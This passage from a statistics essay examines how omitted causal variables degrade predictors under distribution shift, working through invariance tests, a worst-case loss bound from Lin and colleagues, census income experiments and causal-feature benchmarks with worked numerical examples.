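where k is the number of environments, nₑ is the number of observations in environment e, n is their total, Σₑ is the error covariance matrix in environment e, and Σ is the pooled matrix. M is zero if the matrices are identical and grows as they diverge. Several sets usually pass. Instead of intersecting them, Borriero and colleagues choose the one with the best average score on a criterion that rewards fit and penalises extra features.

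This procedure found the correct observed parents in 92% of 50 simulated datasets when the hidden variables were mediators or affected only the outcomes. When Borriero and colleagues added two hidden common causes of a feature and an outcome, it was right in only 18% of runs. A version that allows the errors to be correlated with the features got back to 92%, with 1,000 observations. But that version had an instrument for each of the two affected features, and the researchers specified which features those were, so the result doesn't apply to someone who suspects a missing cause without knowing where it acts.

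Comparing only the errors can also miss a changed slope. Suppose study and teaching have a correlation of 0.6 in one school and −0.6 in another, with all variances equal to 1. The slope of X is 1.6 in the first and 0.4 in the second, but the error variance is 1.64 in both. The test of Peters and colleagues would reject X because it also checks the coefficients. The theorem behind Box's M test here excludes exact coincidences like this one, but detecting a near coincidence would take a lot of data.

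Peters and colleagues describe another way to allow for hidden common causes. For each candidate coefficient b, the analyst checks whether Y − bX has the same distribution in every environment. In schools A and B, the variance of Y − bX is the same only at the true coefficient, b = 1. Regression can't find this b, so the analyst has to try a grid of values, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features.

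### A bound from the strength of the missing cause

All these tests need labelled data from at least two environments. An analyst often has labels from only one, and unlabelled data from the environment where the model will be used. For this case, *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) gives an upper bound on the model's average loss in the environment where it will be used.

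They first adjust for the shift that the recorded features reveal. Each training example gets a weight equal to how common its features are in the new environment divided by how common they are in training. A second model predicts the loss from the features, and the two are combined so that the estimate is right if either the weights or the predicted losses are right. Statisticians call such an estimate doubly robust. Its result is the adjusted loss. It would be correct if the recorded features contained everything that matters. To allow for missing variables, Lin and colleagues add a term:

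worst-case loss = adjusted loss + ρ · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν.

| Factor | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| σ | Typical error in predicting the loss from the recorded features | Training data |
| ν | Root mean square of the weights, equal to 1 if the recorded features have not shifted | Features from both environments |
| C_Y | Square root of the share of σ² that the missing variables would explain, from 0 to 1 | Assumption |
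| C_D | Square root of the proportional increase in ν² if the weights also accounted for the missing variables, from 0 upwards | Assumption |
| ρ | Correlation between the errors in the predicted loss and in the weights that come from leaving the missing variables out | Assumption |

In an invented example, a predictor has an average loss of 0.2 for students with good teachers and 0.6 for students with poor ones. Half the training students have good teachers, but only 20% of students in the new school do. The recorded features are unrelated to teaching quality and have the same distribution in both places, so every weight is 1 and the adjusted loss is 0.4. The actual loss in the new school is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.52.

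If teaching were recorded, students with good teachers would get a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and the others a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. The mean square of these weights is 1.36, so C_D = √0.36 = 0.6. Recording it would also move each predicted loss up or down by 0.2. If σ = 0.5, then C_Y = 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The students whose weight is too low are exactly those whose predicted loss is too low, so ρ = 1. The product is 1 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.12, which is the whole gap between 0.4 and 0.52.

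### Whether ρ is a correlation or its square

Lin and colleagues define ρ as a squared correlation, but their bound then squares ρ again. The bound comes from *Long Story Short*, which defines ρ as the plain correlation. The algebra supports this definition. The gap is the average product of the two errors in the table's last row. These errors average zero and have standard deviations of C_Y·σ and C_D·ν, so their average product is their correlation times C_Y·σ·C_D·ν. With the squared definition, the bound can be too small. If the correlation is 0.5, its square is 0.25, and the bound would be only half the real gap. The two definitions agree when ρ = 1, which is the safe choice for an analyst who doesn't know its value.

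The paper's worst-case formula also adds the product to a loss that nobody can calculate, because that loss is adjusted for all variables, including the missing ones. The product bounds the difference between that loss and the loss adjusted only for recorded features, so the analyst should add the product to the second loss, as above.

ρ can be small even when the missing variable is strong. In an example from *Long Story Short*, a treatment equals U², and the outcome depends on the treatment and on U, which has a standard normal distribution. U accounts for all the remaining variation in both. But U and U² are uncorrelated, so leaving out U causes no bias at all.

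### Choosing the assumed values

Suppose that σ = 0.5 and ν = 1.2, and that the analyst assumes C_Y = C_D = 0.3 and ρ = 1 (all illustrative). The added loss is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.054.

If C_Y and C_D are both 0.3, an adjusted loss of 0.400 becomes a worst case of 0.454. C_Y = 0.3 means that the missing variables would explain 9% of the variation in the loss that the features leave unexplained. C_D = 0.3 means that they would raise the mean square of the weights by 9%, from 1.44 to 1.57. If both values are 0.6, the added loss rises from 0.054 to 0.216.

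The usual way to choose a value such as 0.3 is to pretend that a recorded variable is missing. If the analyst drops attendance from the features and repeats the calculation, the unexplained variance of the loss rises from 0.25 to 0.26, and the mean square of the weights falls from 1.44 to 1.385. Both C_Y and C_D for attendance are then about 0.2. Someone who believes that the quality of teaching could matter 1.5 times as much as attendance, on both measures, would use 0.3. A teacher could judge this comparison more easily than an abstract number, but it is still a judgement. Attendance may have hardly differed between the two environments while teaching differed a great deal.

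C_D needs the most care because it has no upper limit. In the exam example, suppose the short predictor is trained where study and teaching have a correlation of 0.3, then used in a school with a teacher lottery. Hours of study have the same distribution in both places, so the adjusted loss stays at 1.91, but the actual risk is 2.09. With Gaussian variables, C_Y is 0.48, C_D is 0.37, σ is 2.70 and ν is 1. Setting ρ = 1 gives a worst-case risk of 2.39, which is too pessimistic because the actual ρ is 0.38.

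If the training correlation is 0.5 or higher, C_D is infinite. That includes the usual value of 0.6, where the actual risk in the lottery school is only 2.36. Students who study long hours with poor teachers are rare in training but common under a lottery, so a few of them would get enormous weights. Every weight is finite, as Lin and colleagues assume, but the mean square of the weights is infinite, so the bound is useless.

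### When a model's representation loses a cause

For a language model, a cause may be missing because it isn't in the text, such as the writer's background. Lin and colleagues point out that a cause may also be missing when it is in the text. A model works with a representation of the text, a list of numbers calculated from it, and the calculation discards information. For example, a method that counts words gives the same numbers to "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". If the outcome depends on who bit whom, the representation lacks a direct cause that any reader can see in the text. Unlike the omission of an unrecorded variable, this omission can be repaired without collecting new data, by using a better representation.

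The experiments on mathematics problems concern this kind of loss. The training environment is MATH, a collection of high school competition problems. The new environments are two sets of altered problems from the MATH-Perturb benchmark. The simple set changes surface details such as the numbers, and the hard set changes the reasoning a problem requires. Lin and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1, whose training data they expected to include MATH but not the altered problems. They made the adjustment with six representations: two word-counting dictionaries (LIWC and Empath), three older language models (BERT, RoBERTa and MiniLM), and GPT-4.1 itself.

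The adjusted loss was too optimistic for both sets, and more so for the hard one. Since the researchers had the answers to the altered problems, they could raise the product ρ·C_Y·C_D until the worst case matched the actual performance. For example, if the adjusted loss were 0.40, the actual loss 0.52 and σ·ν 0.6, the product would be (0.52 − 0.40)/0.6 = 0.2. Some value of the product will always produce a match, so the match doesn't show that an analyst without the answers would have chosen the right value. The fitted values can still be compared with each other. With every representation, the product was much larger for the hard set than for the simple one, and on the simple set all the representations gave similar values.

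On the hard set the results differed by representation, and GPT-4.1's own representation gave the lowest upper limit and the narrowest range. For most of the others ν² was close to 1, so the original and hard problems were almost indistinguishable in those representations. GPT-4.1's ν² was much larger because its representation captured more of the shift, which left less for the missing variables to explain. For Empath the estimate of ν² was negative, which is impossible for an average of squares. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that the two sets of problems hardly overlap in that representation.

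### Training against the worst case

An analyst can also train a model to minimise the worst-case loss. Lin and colleagues derive a version for regression, classification and text generation in which ν is calculated from each example's weight multiplied by the model's output. The extra term therefore penalises large outputs on heavily weighted examples. As the assumed strength of the missing variables grows, this term pushes all the outputs towards zero. Similarly, in the previous section, large shifts in unfamiliar directions made it best to ignore study hours.

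Lin and colleagues compared this training with two baselines, the doubly robust adjustment alone and no adjustment. All three models were linear and used features from word dictionaries, so these results are about simple text predictors, not large language models.

In the first experiment, the researchers trained on Amazon reviews of musical instruments and tested on reviews of office products. They generated an artificial label from 10 dictionary features and hid a random selection of those features in each of 100 runs, so they could calculate the true values of ρ, C_Y and C_D. Training against the worst case beat the doubly robust baseline by more when the hidden features were stronger. This is the most favourable test, because an analyst in practice doesn't know the true values.

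Two other datasets had real labels. In EmoBank, readers rated sentences from negative to positive on a five-point scale. Lin and colleagues trained on sentences whose writers intended them to be positive and tested on ones meant to be negative. The writer's intention affects how readers see a sentence, but it isn't among the features. The other dataset contains comments labelled as hate speech or not, with comments from Reddit used for training and comments from the social network Gab used for testing. For both datasets, the researchers tried 11 values of ρ·C_Y·C_D and calculated a benchmark by treating MPNet, a model with a richer representation, as if it had nothing missing.

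When the product of ρ, C_Y and C_D is set to 0, the method is the same as the doubly robust baseline. As the product increased, performance in the new environment improved and then declined. Performance was best at about 0.8 for EmoBank and about 0.06 for hate speech. Since neither ρ nor C_Y can exceed 1, a product of 0.8 requires C_D to be at least 0.8, so the missing variables would have to raise the mean square of the weights by at least 64%. A product of 0.06 requires C_Y and C_D to be only about 0.24 each if ρ = 1.

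An analyst who used EmoBank's best value for the hate speech data would therefore assume missing variables 13 times too strong, and Lin and colleagues warn that too pessimistic a bound makes the model worse. They found the best values using labels from the new environment, which an analyst who needs the bound doesn't have. They infer that the model's inputs miss much of EmoBank's shift but little of the shift from Reddit to Gab. They also suggest that Reddit and Gab may not differ much, because the dataset's creators chose Reddit communities whose users were likely to resemble Gab's.

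## Real datasets with causes left out and put back

Researchers can test the effect of a missing cause more directly by adding it and measuring the accuracy again. Even without a complete list of causes, they can train a model on shorter and longer lists of recorded features and compare the results in a new environment. Studies from 2023 and 2024 did this with census, medical and school records, and later work has tried to explain their results. The outcomes are all yes-or-no, such as whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, so the researchers measured accuracy, the percentage of correct predictions, instead of squared error.

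### Two costs of a missing cause

Leaving out a cause can lower accuracy through lost information or lost invariance. When information is lost, the remaining features can't account for everything the missing cause does, so even the best predictor that uses them makes larger errors in every environment, including the training data. When invariance is lost, the relation the model learned in training is wrong in the new environment, so this loss lowers accuracy only after something shifts.

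For the school with a teacher lottery in the earlier exam example, the full-parent predictor has a risk of 1, the best predictor from study hours alone 2, and the short predictor 2.36. Leaving out teaching therefore raises the risk by 1.36. Lost information accounts for 1.00 of this increase, and lost invariance accounts for the other 0.36, which is the short predictor's regret.

This calculation requires labelled data from the new school to fit a second predictor there, but benchmark studies usually report only how well models trained elsewhere perform. From those results, an analyst can see that the omission adds 0.64 to the error in training and 1.36 in the new school, and attribute the increase of 0.72 to the shift. This increase is only a rough guide to the error from lost invariance. Here, half of it comes from lost information instead, because hours of study are no longer a sign of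 good teaching in the lottery school. The increase can also understate lost invariance. If the correlation falls to −1, the increase is 1.92, but lost invariance adds 2.56.

### English ability in California and Puerto Rico

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, give the clearest example of a feature that matters only after a shift. They used the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey to train models on 20,000 Californians to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, from nine features including age, education, occupation and hours of work. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, predicted correctly for 81.7% of Californians but only 71.4% of Puerto Ricans.

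Such a drop can come from a change in the features, if Puerto Rico has more people whose incomes are hard to predict. It can also come from a change in the relation between features and income, if people with the same recorded features earn different amounts in the two places. To separate these, Liu and colleagues used DISDE, a method that compares the two places on a shared population. A combination of features with frequency p in California and q in Puerto Rico gets a weight proportional to pq/(p + q) in the shared population. A combination that occurs in only one place gets no weight, because there is nobody in the other place to compare with.

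The method then goes from California to Puerto Rico in three steps and measures the change in accuracy at each:

1. It replaces Californians with the shared population but keeps Californian incomes, so only the features change.
2. It keeps the shared population and switches to Puerto Rican incomes, so only the relation changes.
3. It replaces the shared population with actual Puerto Ricans, so only the features change.

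The second step accounted for 89% of the drop, or about 9.2 points.

Liu and colleagues looked for the people whose incomes the Californian relation described badly. They trained one income model on each place's data, weighted to match the shared population, and measured how much the two models' predictions differed for each person. They then fitted a small decision tree to these differences to get simple descriptions of the affected groups. For XGBoost, the largest differences were among college graduates who worked about 35 to 50 hours a week in fields such as management, finance, law and education. Adding 250 labelled records from this group to the training data improved accuracy in Puerto Rico more than adding 250 from randomly chosen Puerto Ricans.

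These jobs usually require good communication, and Spanish is the main language in Puerto Rico. The standard dataset has no feature for language, but the underlying survey does, so Liu and colleagues added each person's English ability from the survey. With it, XGBoost correctly classified 81.8% of Californians and 79.7% of Puerto Ricans, and the drop in accuracy shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. All 22 algorithms they tested became more accurate in Puerto Rico.

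Adding the feature gained only 0.1 points in California, so a developer who tested it there would probably have discarded it. An invented example shows how this can happen. Among college-educated managers in both places, 80% of those who are fluent in English and 20% of the others earn more than $50,000. If 95% of Californian managers are fluent, 77% of them have high incomes. A model without the language feature predicts a high income for all of them and is right 77% of the time, while a model with the feature is right 80% of the time. If only 20% of Puerto Rican managers are fluent, the model without the feature is right 32% of the time there, and the model with it is still right 80% of the time. Refitted in Puerto Rico, the model without the feature would predict a low income for every manager and be right 68% of the time. Of the 48 points it loses in Puerto Rico, refitting recovers 36,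 which are lost invariance, and the other 12 are lost information.

The same feature brought no significant gain in South Dakota, where accuracy had fallen by 9.9 points and the change in the relation accounted for 65% of the drop. Most people in South Dakota speak English, so language is unlikely to explain why Californian predictions fail there, and the model still lacked whatever does. A feature that repairs a model for one new environment may do nothing for another, and Liu and colleagues advise choosing new features with the target environment in mind.

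The case is limited evidence about causes. Liu and colleagues call it an illustration, not a rigorous analysis, and they chose the feature after examining labelled data from Puerto Rico. English ability may have improved the predictions without being the missing cause. A model trained in California learns that people with limited English tend to earn less, so it predicts lower incomes in Puerto Rico, where many people have limited English. Incomes there are lower for other reasons too, so the predictions would improve even if English had no effect on pay. Nastl and Hardt list English ability as only arguably a cause of income, because people also need money to pay for language courses.

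Liu and colleagues repeated the split for many pairs of places and years. In 169 pairs accuracy fell by more than 8 points, and in 87.2% of these the change in the relation accounted for more than half of the drop. They conjecture that missing features are the reason. Tables about people omit economic and political conditions that vary from place to place, whereas an image or a text usually contains most of what determines its label. But English ability is the only feature they put back. A lower local wage level would also change the relation, and it could count as a missing cause or as a different equation, like the class-size results in the first section.

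One of their comparisons does not support the conjecture, though it appears to. Liu and colleagues created a shift within California by training mostly on younger people and testing mostly on older ones. Accuracy fell by 11.2 points, and none of the drop came from a change in the relation between the features and income. This would be true whatever the dataset omits, because age is one of the features, and choosing people by a recorded feature leaves that relation unchanged. So the result is not evidence that unrecorded economic conditions are similar for people in the same state, which Liu and colleagues take it to confirm.

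They also found that training accuracy does little to reveal a changed relation. They trained each of the 22 algorithms with 200 different settings and compared the models' accuracy in the old and new environments. In the age experiment, accuracy before the shift explained 84% of the variation in accuracy after it. It explained 50% from California to South Dakota and only 19% from California to Puerto Rico.

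### Three sets of features in 16 tasks

Nastl and Hardt's comparison of 16 tasks, published a year later, also works as a test of leaving out causes, because the cautious list of causes described in the first section omits many likely ones. Their models used that list, the wider "arguably causal" list, or all the features.

| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 |
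| Unemployment | 26 | 21 | 11 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Death in hospital | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |
| Answers in an online learning tool | 15 | 13 | 9 |

For income, the four cautious features are age, gender, race and place of birth. The wider list also includes education, occupation and hours of work. Education is left off the cautious list because a family's income can pay for college, and occupation and hours are left off because people with other income may choose their jobs differently. These are sensible reasons to doubt the direction of causation, but a model without occupation or hours is missing some of the most important direct causes of income.

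For each list, Nastl and Hardt trained up to 23 kinds of model with 50 settings each. They chose the best settings using data from the training environments, then tested the models in a new environment, such as New England for income and the southern states for voting. Allowing for statistical error, the models with all the features had the highest accuracy in both the training and new environments in all 16 tasks. The models with the wider list also beat those with the cautious list in all 16.

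The shift gap is the difference between accuracy in the training environments and accuracy in a new one, so a causal predictor can be less accurate in training and still have a smaller gap. In 7 tasks, the gap was significantly smaller with all the features than with the cautious list, and in most of the others the two gaps were similar. The cautious list had the smaller gap only for death in hospital, because the model predicted the more common outcome for every patient. The gaps with the wider list and with all the features were indistinguishable in 15 tasks.

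In 7 of the 16 tasks, models with the cautious list did little more than predict the more common outcome for everybody. A model that does this in effect leaves out every cause. Its accuracy equals the share of people with that outcome, so it changes whenever any cause makes the outcome more or less common. Reddy and colleagues, who reused eight of the tasks, report an example but don't comment on it. One method they tested on income was right 67.91% of the time in training and 60.20% of the time in New England, with identical results in all five training runs, almost certainly because it predicted a low income for everyone. The accuracy of a neural network that used the features fell only from 82.9% to 81.5%. More features reduce the shift gap, probably in part because they account for differences in how common the outcome is.

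Features that are effects of the outcome also helped, which is harder to reconcile with the causal argument. Nastl and Hardt identified such features in five tasks. For example, being unemployed affects how many weeks someone worked in the past year. Models using only these features did no better in training than always predicting the more common outcome, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new environment. Yet adding these features to the cautious or the wider list improved accuracy in the new environment in all five tasks.

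The exam example gives one possible explanation. Let the features be hours of study, X, and the reported score from the first section, Z = Y + η. When teaching is left out and its correlation with hours is 0.6 in training, the best predictor is 0.61X + 0.62Z, with a training risk of 0.62. In a school that assigns teachers by lottery, its risk is 0.72, compared with 2.36 for the predictor that uses only hours. The reported score partly makes up for the missing cause because teaching affects the real score. This benefit depends on students reporting their scores as accurately as before. If the variance of η rises to 9, the risk in the lottery school is 3.81, which is worse than using only hours.

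Methods that search for stable relations require at least two training environments, which eight tasks had. They did not improve on ordinary models with the wider list in any of these tasks. Causal discovery algorithms rarely returned a set of variables, and the few sets they did return were always worse than the wider list. One of these algorithms, PC, returned weeks worked as a cause of unemployment, which reverses the likely direction.

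### Removing one feature at a time

Any list of causes that experts draw up will contain mistakes, so Nastl and Hardt tested whether a single mistake could have changed their conclusion. They removed each feature from the cautious list in turn, retrained the models, and compared them with models that had all the features. In all but one task, none of the shortened lists gave higher accuracy in the new environment than the full set. They also added features one at a time to the wider list, and accuracy in the new environment stayed the same or improved. Finally, they drew 500 random subsets of the features in each of 14 tasks. None was significantly better than the full set, except for a few in the task that was the exception before.

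These tests reduce the risk that one wrong label determined the ranking of the lists. They are weaker evidence of what happens when a nearly complete list loses a cause, because the cautious lists were far from complete. Deleting one more feature can't make much difference to a model that already predicts the more common outcome for almost everyone.

The exception is ASSISTments, an online learning tool. The task is to predict whether a student will answer a problem correctly on the first attempt, and the environments are different schools. One feature is the skill the problem tests, such as rounding. Although the skill clearly affects whether a student gets the answer right, removing it from the cautious list raised accuracy in new schools above that of the full set. Every random subset that beat the full set also lacked the skill. Nastl and Hardt call this an oddity and leave it to others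 to explain.

They point out that this doesn't help the case for causal predictors, since the feature that did harm is one of the clearest causes in their study. But the harm may have come from a missing cause that changes the effect of a recorded one. The dataset doesn't record what each school has taught, and teaching probably changes how hard a given skill is for its students. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that half the problems test fractions and half test rounding. The training schools have taught fractions well, so their students get 80% of the fraction problems right and 30% of the rounding ones. At a new school that has taught rounding well instead, these rates are reversed. A model that uses the skill predicts success on fractions and failure on rounding, so it is right 75% of the time in the training schools and 25% in the new one. A model without the skill predicts success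 on every problem and is right 55% of the time in both places.

Under this explanation, the skill would be a safe feature if the data included what students had been taught. Without that second cause, the effect of the skill varies from school to school, just as the value of an hour of study varied with the quality of teaching in the earlier example. A more mundane possibility is that some skills were rare in the training schools, so the models learned their difficulty badly, or that the new schools included skills the models had never seen. Comparing the success rate on each skill across schools would help distinguish the two explanations.

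### How much accuracy each set loses

Reddy and colleagues trained models on eight of the 16 tasks with the same three lists. Their reported average accuracies can be used to separate the accuracy lost in training from the accuracy lost to the shift. The figures below are for XGBoost, averaged over five random choices of settings.

| Features | Training environments | New environments | Shift gap |
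|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 81.2% | 69.9% | 11.3 |
| Arguably causal | 84.8% | 76.7% | 8.1 |
| All | 85.2% | 77.0% | 8.2 |

These numbers come from a May 2025 preprint, and *When Shifts Happen*, the slides for the paper's 2026 presentation at the machine-learning conference ICLR, repeats them. An online summary of the conference version of Reddy and colleagues' paper gives lower accuracies in new environments (64.35%, 72.80% and 72.90%). In both versions, the three lists rank in the same order, going from the cautious list to the wider one adds 7 to 8 points in new environments, and including everything else adds at most 0.3 points.

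By the preprint's figures, using the cautious list instead of all the features loses 4.0 points in training and 7.1 in new environments, so more than half of the loss is present before anything shifts. The next table compares this with the case of English ability.

| What the model lacks | Cost in training | Cost in the new environment | Extra after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| English ability (California to Puerto Rico) | 0.1 | 8.3 | 8.2 |
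| Everything outside the cautious list (eight tasks) | 4.0 | 7.1 | 3.1 |
| Everything outside the wider list (eight tasks) | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.1 |

Omitting English ability had almost no visible effect until the model was used in new environments. The cautious lists perform clearly worse in training too, which an ordinary test there would reveal. Lost invariance may account for some of the extra 3.1 points, but there is no way to tell how much without models fitted in the new environments.

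Moving from the cautious list of features to the wider one accounts for 6.8 of the 7.1 points of improvement. This step restores education, occupation, current health habits and similar features that were already in the dataset. Some of these may be effects as well as causes, so the step is not a clean test of restoring missing direct causes. Still, it suggests that anyone building a causal predictor should worry more about leaving out doubtful causes than about including them.

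The extra features helped XGBoost but didn't always help other models. For a neural network, adding the features outside the wider list raised accuracy in training from 81.9% to 83.6% but lowered it in new environments from 73.8% to 73.3%, as an unstable association would. A small shift gap is not enough reason to choose a model, as two methods in the study designed to find stable relations show. With all the features, invariant risk minimisation had a gap of only 6.3 points, but it was right just 64.9% of the time in new environments. The other method was more accurate in new environments than in training, but its accuracy there was only 63.1%.

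When Reddy and colleagues properly tuned the neural network on five of the tasks, its gap averaged 2.8 points, compared with 10.4 for the untuned network on all eight. The five exclude public health insurance, high blood pressure and ASSISTments, so most of the difference comes from either the tuning or the omission of those three tasks.

### Whether hidden common causes explain the results

Reddy and colleagues argue that the advantage of using all the features comes from hidden confounding, meaning unrecorded common causes of the features and the outcome whose distribution differs between environments. They give the same explanation in the final abstract and the conference slides. They say features that aren't causes help because they act as proxies for the missing common causes, a theory covered in the next section. Their argument from real data starts with measurements of how much four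 distributions changed: the features, the outcome, the features given the outcome, and the outcome given the features. All four had changed in all eight tasks, which they take in the preprint to indicate hidden confounding.

Three of these changes are weak evidence, because compulsory study hall would produce them even if the data included every direct cause of the score. The argument therefore depends on the fourth change, in the outcome given the features.

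To measure that change, Reddy and colleagues use conditional mutual information, I(Y; E | X), which is how much knowing the environment E reduces uncertainty about the outcome Y among people with the same features X. It is zero if the relation between X and Y is the same in every environment. A yes-or-no outcome has at most 1 bit of uncertainty, so I(Y; E | X) can't exceed 1 bit, or 0.69 in natural units. But the reported values are between 1.88 and 2.13 in seven of the eight tasks. Only the value for ASSISTments, 0.37, is possible.

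The error probably comes from the estimation method. Reddy and colleagues took ten random samples of 40,000 records from each dataset and estimated entropy with a standard toolbox, npeet, according to their published code. It uses the distances between neighbouring data points, a method designed for continuous variables. With a yes-or-no outcome and features such as sex or occupation, many records are exactly the same distance apart, and these ties can badly distort the estimates.

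The other three measurements offer a check, because an identity connects all four:

I(Y; E | X) = I(Y; E) + I(X; E | Y) − I(X; E).

For hospital readmission, the reported values on the right are 0.068, 0.107 and 0.097. These imply 0.078 on the left, but the reported value there is 2.032. Across the eight tasks, the implied values run from 0.02 to 0.42, so the four sets of estimates are inconsistent with each other.

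Even the implied values may be too high. In the income task, the method that apparently predicted a low income for everyone was right 67.91% of the time in training and 60.20% in New England. If so, those percentages are the shares of people with low incomes in the two places. With equal numbers of records from each place, I(Y; E) would be about 0.005 bits, but the reported value is 0.075.

Reddy and colleagues tested whether each average differed from zero across the ten samples, and it always did, with a p-value of practically zero. This test measures how consistent the estimates are, so a method that returns about 2 every time will pass even if the true value is zero. They also found that their estimates for the income task hardly changed with sample size, but estimates can be stable in this way and still be wrong.

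They also report that giving XGBoost more features reduced the estimated change in the relation in 89% of comparisons. That would fit the idea that the added features make up for missing causes, but the estimates come from the same toolbox.

Even a correct estimate above zero would not establish that there are hidden common causes, because the relation can also change for the other reasons given earlier, such as a shift in an unrelated missing cause or a different equation for the outcome. These explanations are hard to tell apart in the food stamps task, one of the eight. Reddy and colleagues note that each state has its own eligibility rules. A rule that changes who gets food stamps without affecting anyone's household is a missing cause or a different equation, but not a common cause. They also suggest that a state's economic policies may influence both household income and the receipt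 of food stamps, which would make those policies a common cause. They found candidates for such causes by asking the language model GPT-4o to list some, so these are only possibilities.

Nastl and Hardt offer another explanation, which does not require a hidden cause. If every environment is a reweighted version of the others, the most accurate predictor in one is the most accurate in all, and a model that comes close to it should use every available feature. This is correct if the weights depend only on the features. It also holds under some changes in the relation between the features and the outcome, because the best yes-or-no prediction for a group stays the same until the probability crosses one half. If the share of high earners in a group falls from 80% to 60%, the best prediction is still a high income, although it is right less often. Their simulations also suggest that causal features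 become the best choice only after a strong shift, which agrees with the formulas for shifts in study hours.

This explanation is plausible for mild shifts, such as those where a model with all the features loses a point or two. It can't explain the move from California to Puerto Rico, where the relation changed substantially and adding one feature removed most of the loss. But Liu and colleagues chose their 169 pairs because accuracy had dropped sharply, so their percentages may overstate how often the relation changes in new environments in general. Each explanation may hold for some of the tasks.

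Later work has mostly built methods for these shifts. In *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*, Prashant, Khatami and colleagues assume that an unrecorded common cause has shifted. According to Reddy and colleagues, their method trains a separate model for each value of the hidden cause and assumes that every value in the new environment also appeared in training. *CausalShift* (2026), a preprint, addresses the problem that developers often try to adapt a model without first diagnosing why it got worse. It offers software that links the diagnosis to the choice of method.

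A direct test of the competing explanations may not need new data. Nastl and Hardt set aside some records from each new environment and never used them. Someone could fit a model to those records using the cautious list and compare its accuracy with that of a model fitted to the training data using the same list. The difference would estimate how much of the loss in each task is due to lost invariance.

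## Ways to reduce the damage

The simplest remedy is to record the missing cause, as Liu and colleagues did when they added English ability to their income data. When that isn't possible, an analyst may still be able to use a rough measurement of the cause, some data from the new environment, or a second dataset that includes the cause. The robust predictor between the short and true-coefficient ones needs no new variable, but it requires β and a limit on the shift. Each remedy rests on an assumption that the training data usually can't confirm.

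### A noisy measurement of the missing cause

Suppose that inspectors rate each student's teacher, and let the rating be

W = U + ν,

where ν is the inspector's error, with variance 0.64, and is independent of everything else. (In the earlier funding example, W stood for something else.) The rating is a proxy for teaching quality. Like funding, it isn't a direct cause of the score.

Since Y = X + U + ε, the best predictor is X plus the best estimate of U. Hours of study alone give the estimate 0.6X, whose error has variance 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. The rating gives the estimate W, whose error has the same variance. The two errors are independent, so the best estimate of U is the average of the two estimates, 0.3X + 0.5W. The predictor is therefore 1.3X + 0.5W, and the bias in the coefficient of X falls from 0.6 to 0.3.

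The error of this predictor is 0.5(U − 0.6X) − 0.5ν + ε. In a school where X and U have correlation r1, the variance of U − 0.6X is 1.36 − 1.2r1, as in the section on worst-case error, so the risk is

1 + 0.25(1.36 − 1.2r1) + 0.25 × 0.64 = 1.5 − 0.3r1.

A fall of 0.1 in the correlation now adds 0.03 to the risk instead of 0.12. The same steps work for other noise levels:

| Noise variance of the rating | Predictor | Risk at r1 = 0.6 (training) | Risk at r1 = 0 | Risk at r1 = −0.6 |
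|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rating | 1.6X | 1.64 | 2.36 | 3.08 |
| 2.56 | 1.48X + 0.2W | 1.51 | 1.97 | 2.43 |
| 0.64 | 1.3X + 0.5W | 1.32 | 1.50 | 1.68 |
| 0.16 | 1.12X + 0.8W | 1.13 | 1.16 | 1.19 |
| 0 (U itself) | X + W | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The rating helps most where the short predictor does worst. At a noise variance of 0.64, it lowers the risk by 0.32 in training and by 1.40 at a correlation of −0.6, so testing only on the training schools would underestimate how much the rating helps. Averaging four ratings with independent errors of variance 0.64 reduces the noise variance to 0.16, so the row for 0.16 applies.

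The analyst needs the rating in the new school as well as in training, and the rating must relate to teaching in the same way in both. If inspectors in the new school rate every teacher 2 points higher, every prediction is 1 point too high, which adds 1 to the risk. If their scale runs the other way, so that low numbers are good and W = −U + ν, the risk in a school with a teacher lottery is 3.50, worse than the 2.36 without the rating. If the ratings are pure noise, the risk there is 2.25, still slightly better than without the rating, because the predictor gives less weight to X.

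*Causality and Distribution Shift* (Thams, 2022) includes joint work on linear predictors that minimize worst-case risk when the average of a hidden common cause shifts and the analyst has proxies for it. In the exam example, let X = 0.6U + η, and suppose the average quality of teaching could shift by up to 2 in either direction. The least-squares predictor, 1.3X + 0.5W, then has a worst-case risk of 1.73. The predictor with the lowest worst-case risk is about 1.40X + 0.67W. Its risk is 1.40 in training and at most 1.43 under these shifts. It gives more weight to both features because both rise when teaching improves.

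Calculating these weights requires the noise variance of the rating, which training data with only one proxy generally can't determine. Two ratings on the same scale with independent errors are enough, because their covariance equals the variance of U and the rest of each rating's variance is noise.

### Whether extra features make the relation more stable

Reddy and colleagues support their explanation of the benchmark results with a theory of proxies. They call a feature informative if it is neither a cause nor an effect of the outcome, direct or indirect, but still helps to predict it within an environment when the other features are known. They argue that adding such features always reduces the change in the outcome relation, I(Y; E | X). Their proof uses an identity:

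I(Y; E | X) − I(Y; E | X, W) = I(Y; W | X) − I(Y; W | X, E).

The left side is the reduction. The right side is the information the rating gives about the score when the school is unknown, minus the information it gives when the school is known. This difference is positive if part of what the rating reveals is which school the student attends. Reddy and colleagues assume it is positive because conditioning on another variable usually reduces mutual information.

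Adding a proxy for a hidden cause can sometimes make a predictor less stable. Suppose the hidden cause has two parts, a teacher's skill and a teacher's reputation. Skill affects study hours and scores, while reputation affects only the teacher's rating. Each part has the same distribution in two schools, but the correlation between them is 0.6 in one school and −0.6 in the other. The relation between hours and scores is then the same in both schools, but the relation between scores and the pair of hours and rating is not. The result that proxies usually help is therefore a good guide only for proxies with a stable link to the part of the hidden cause that matters.

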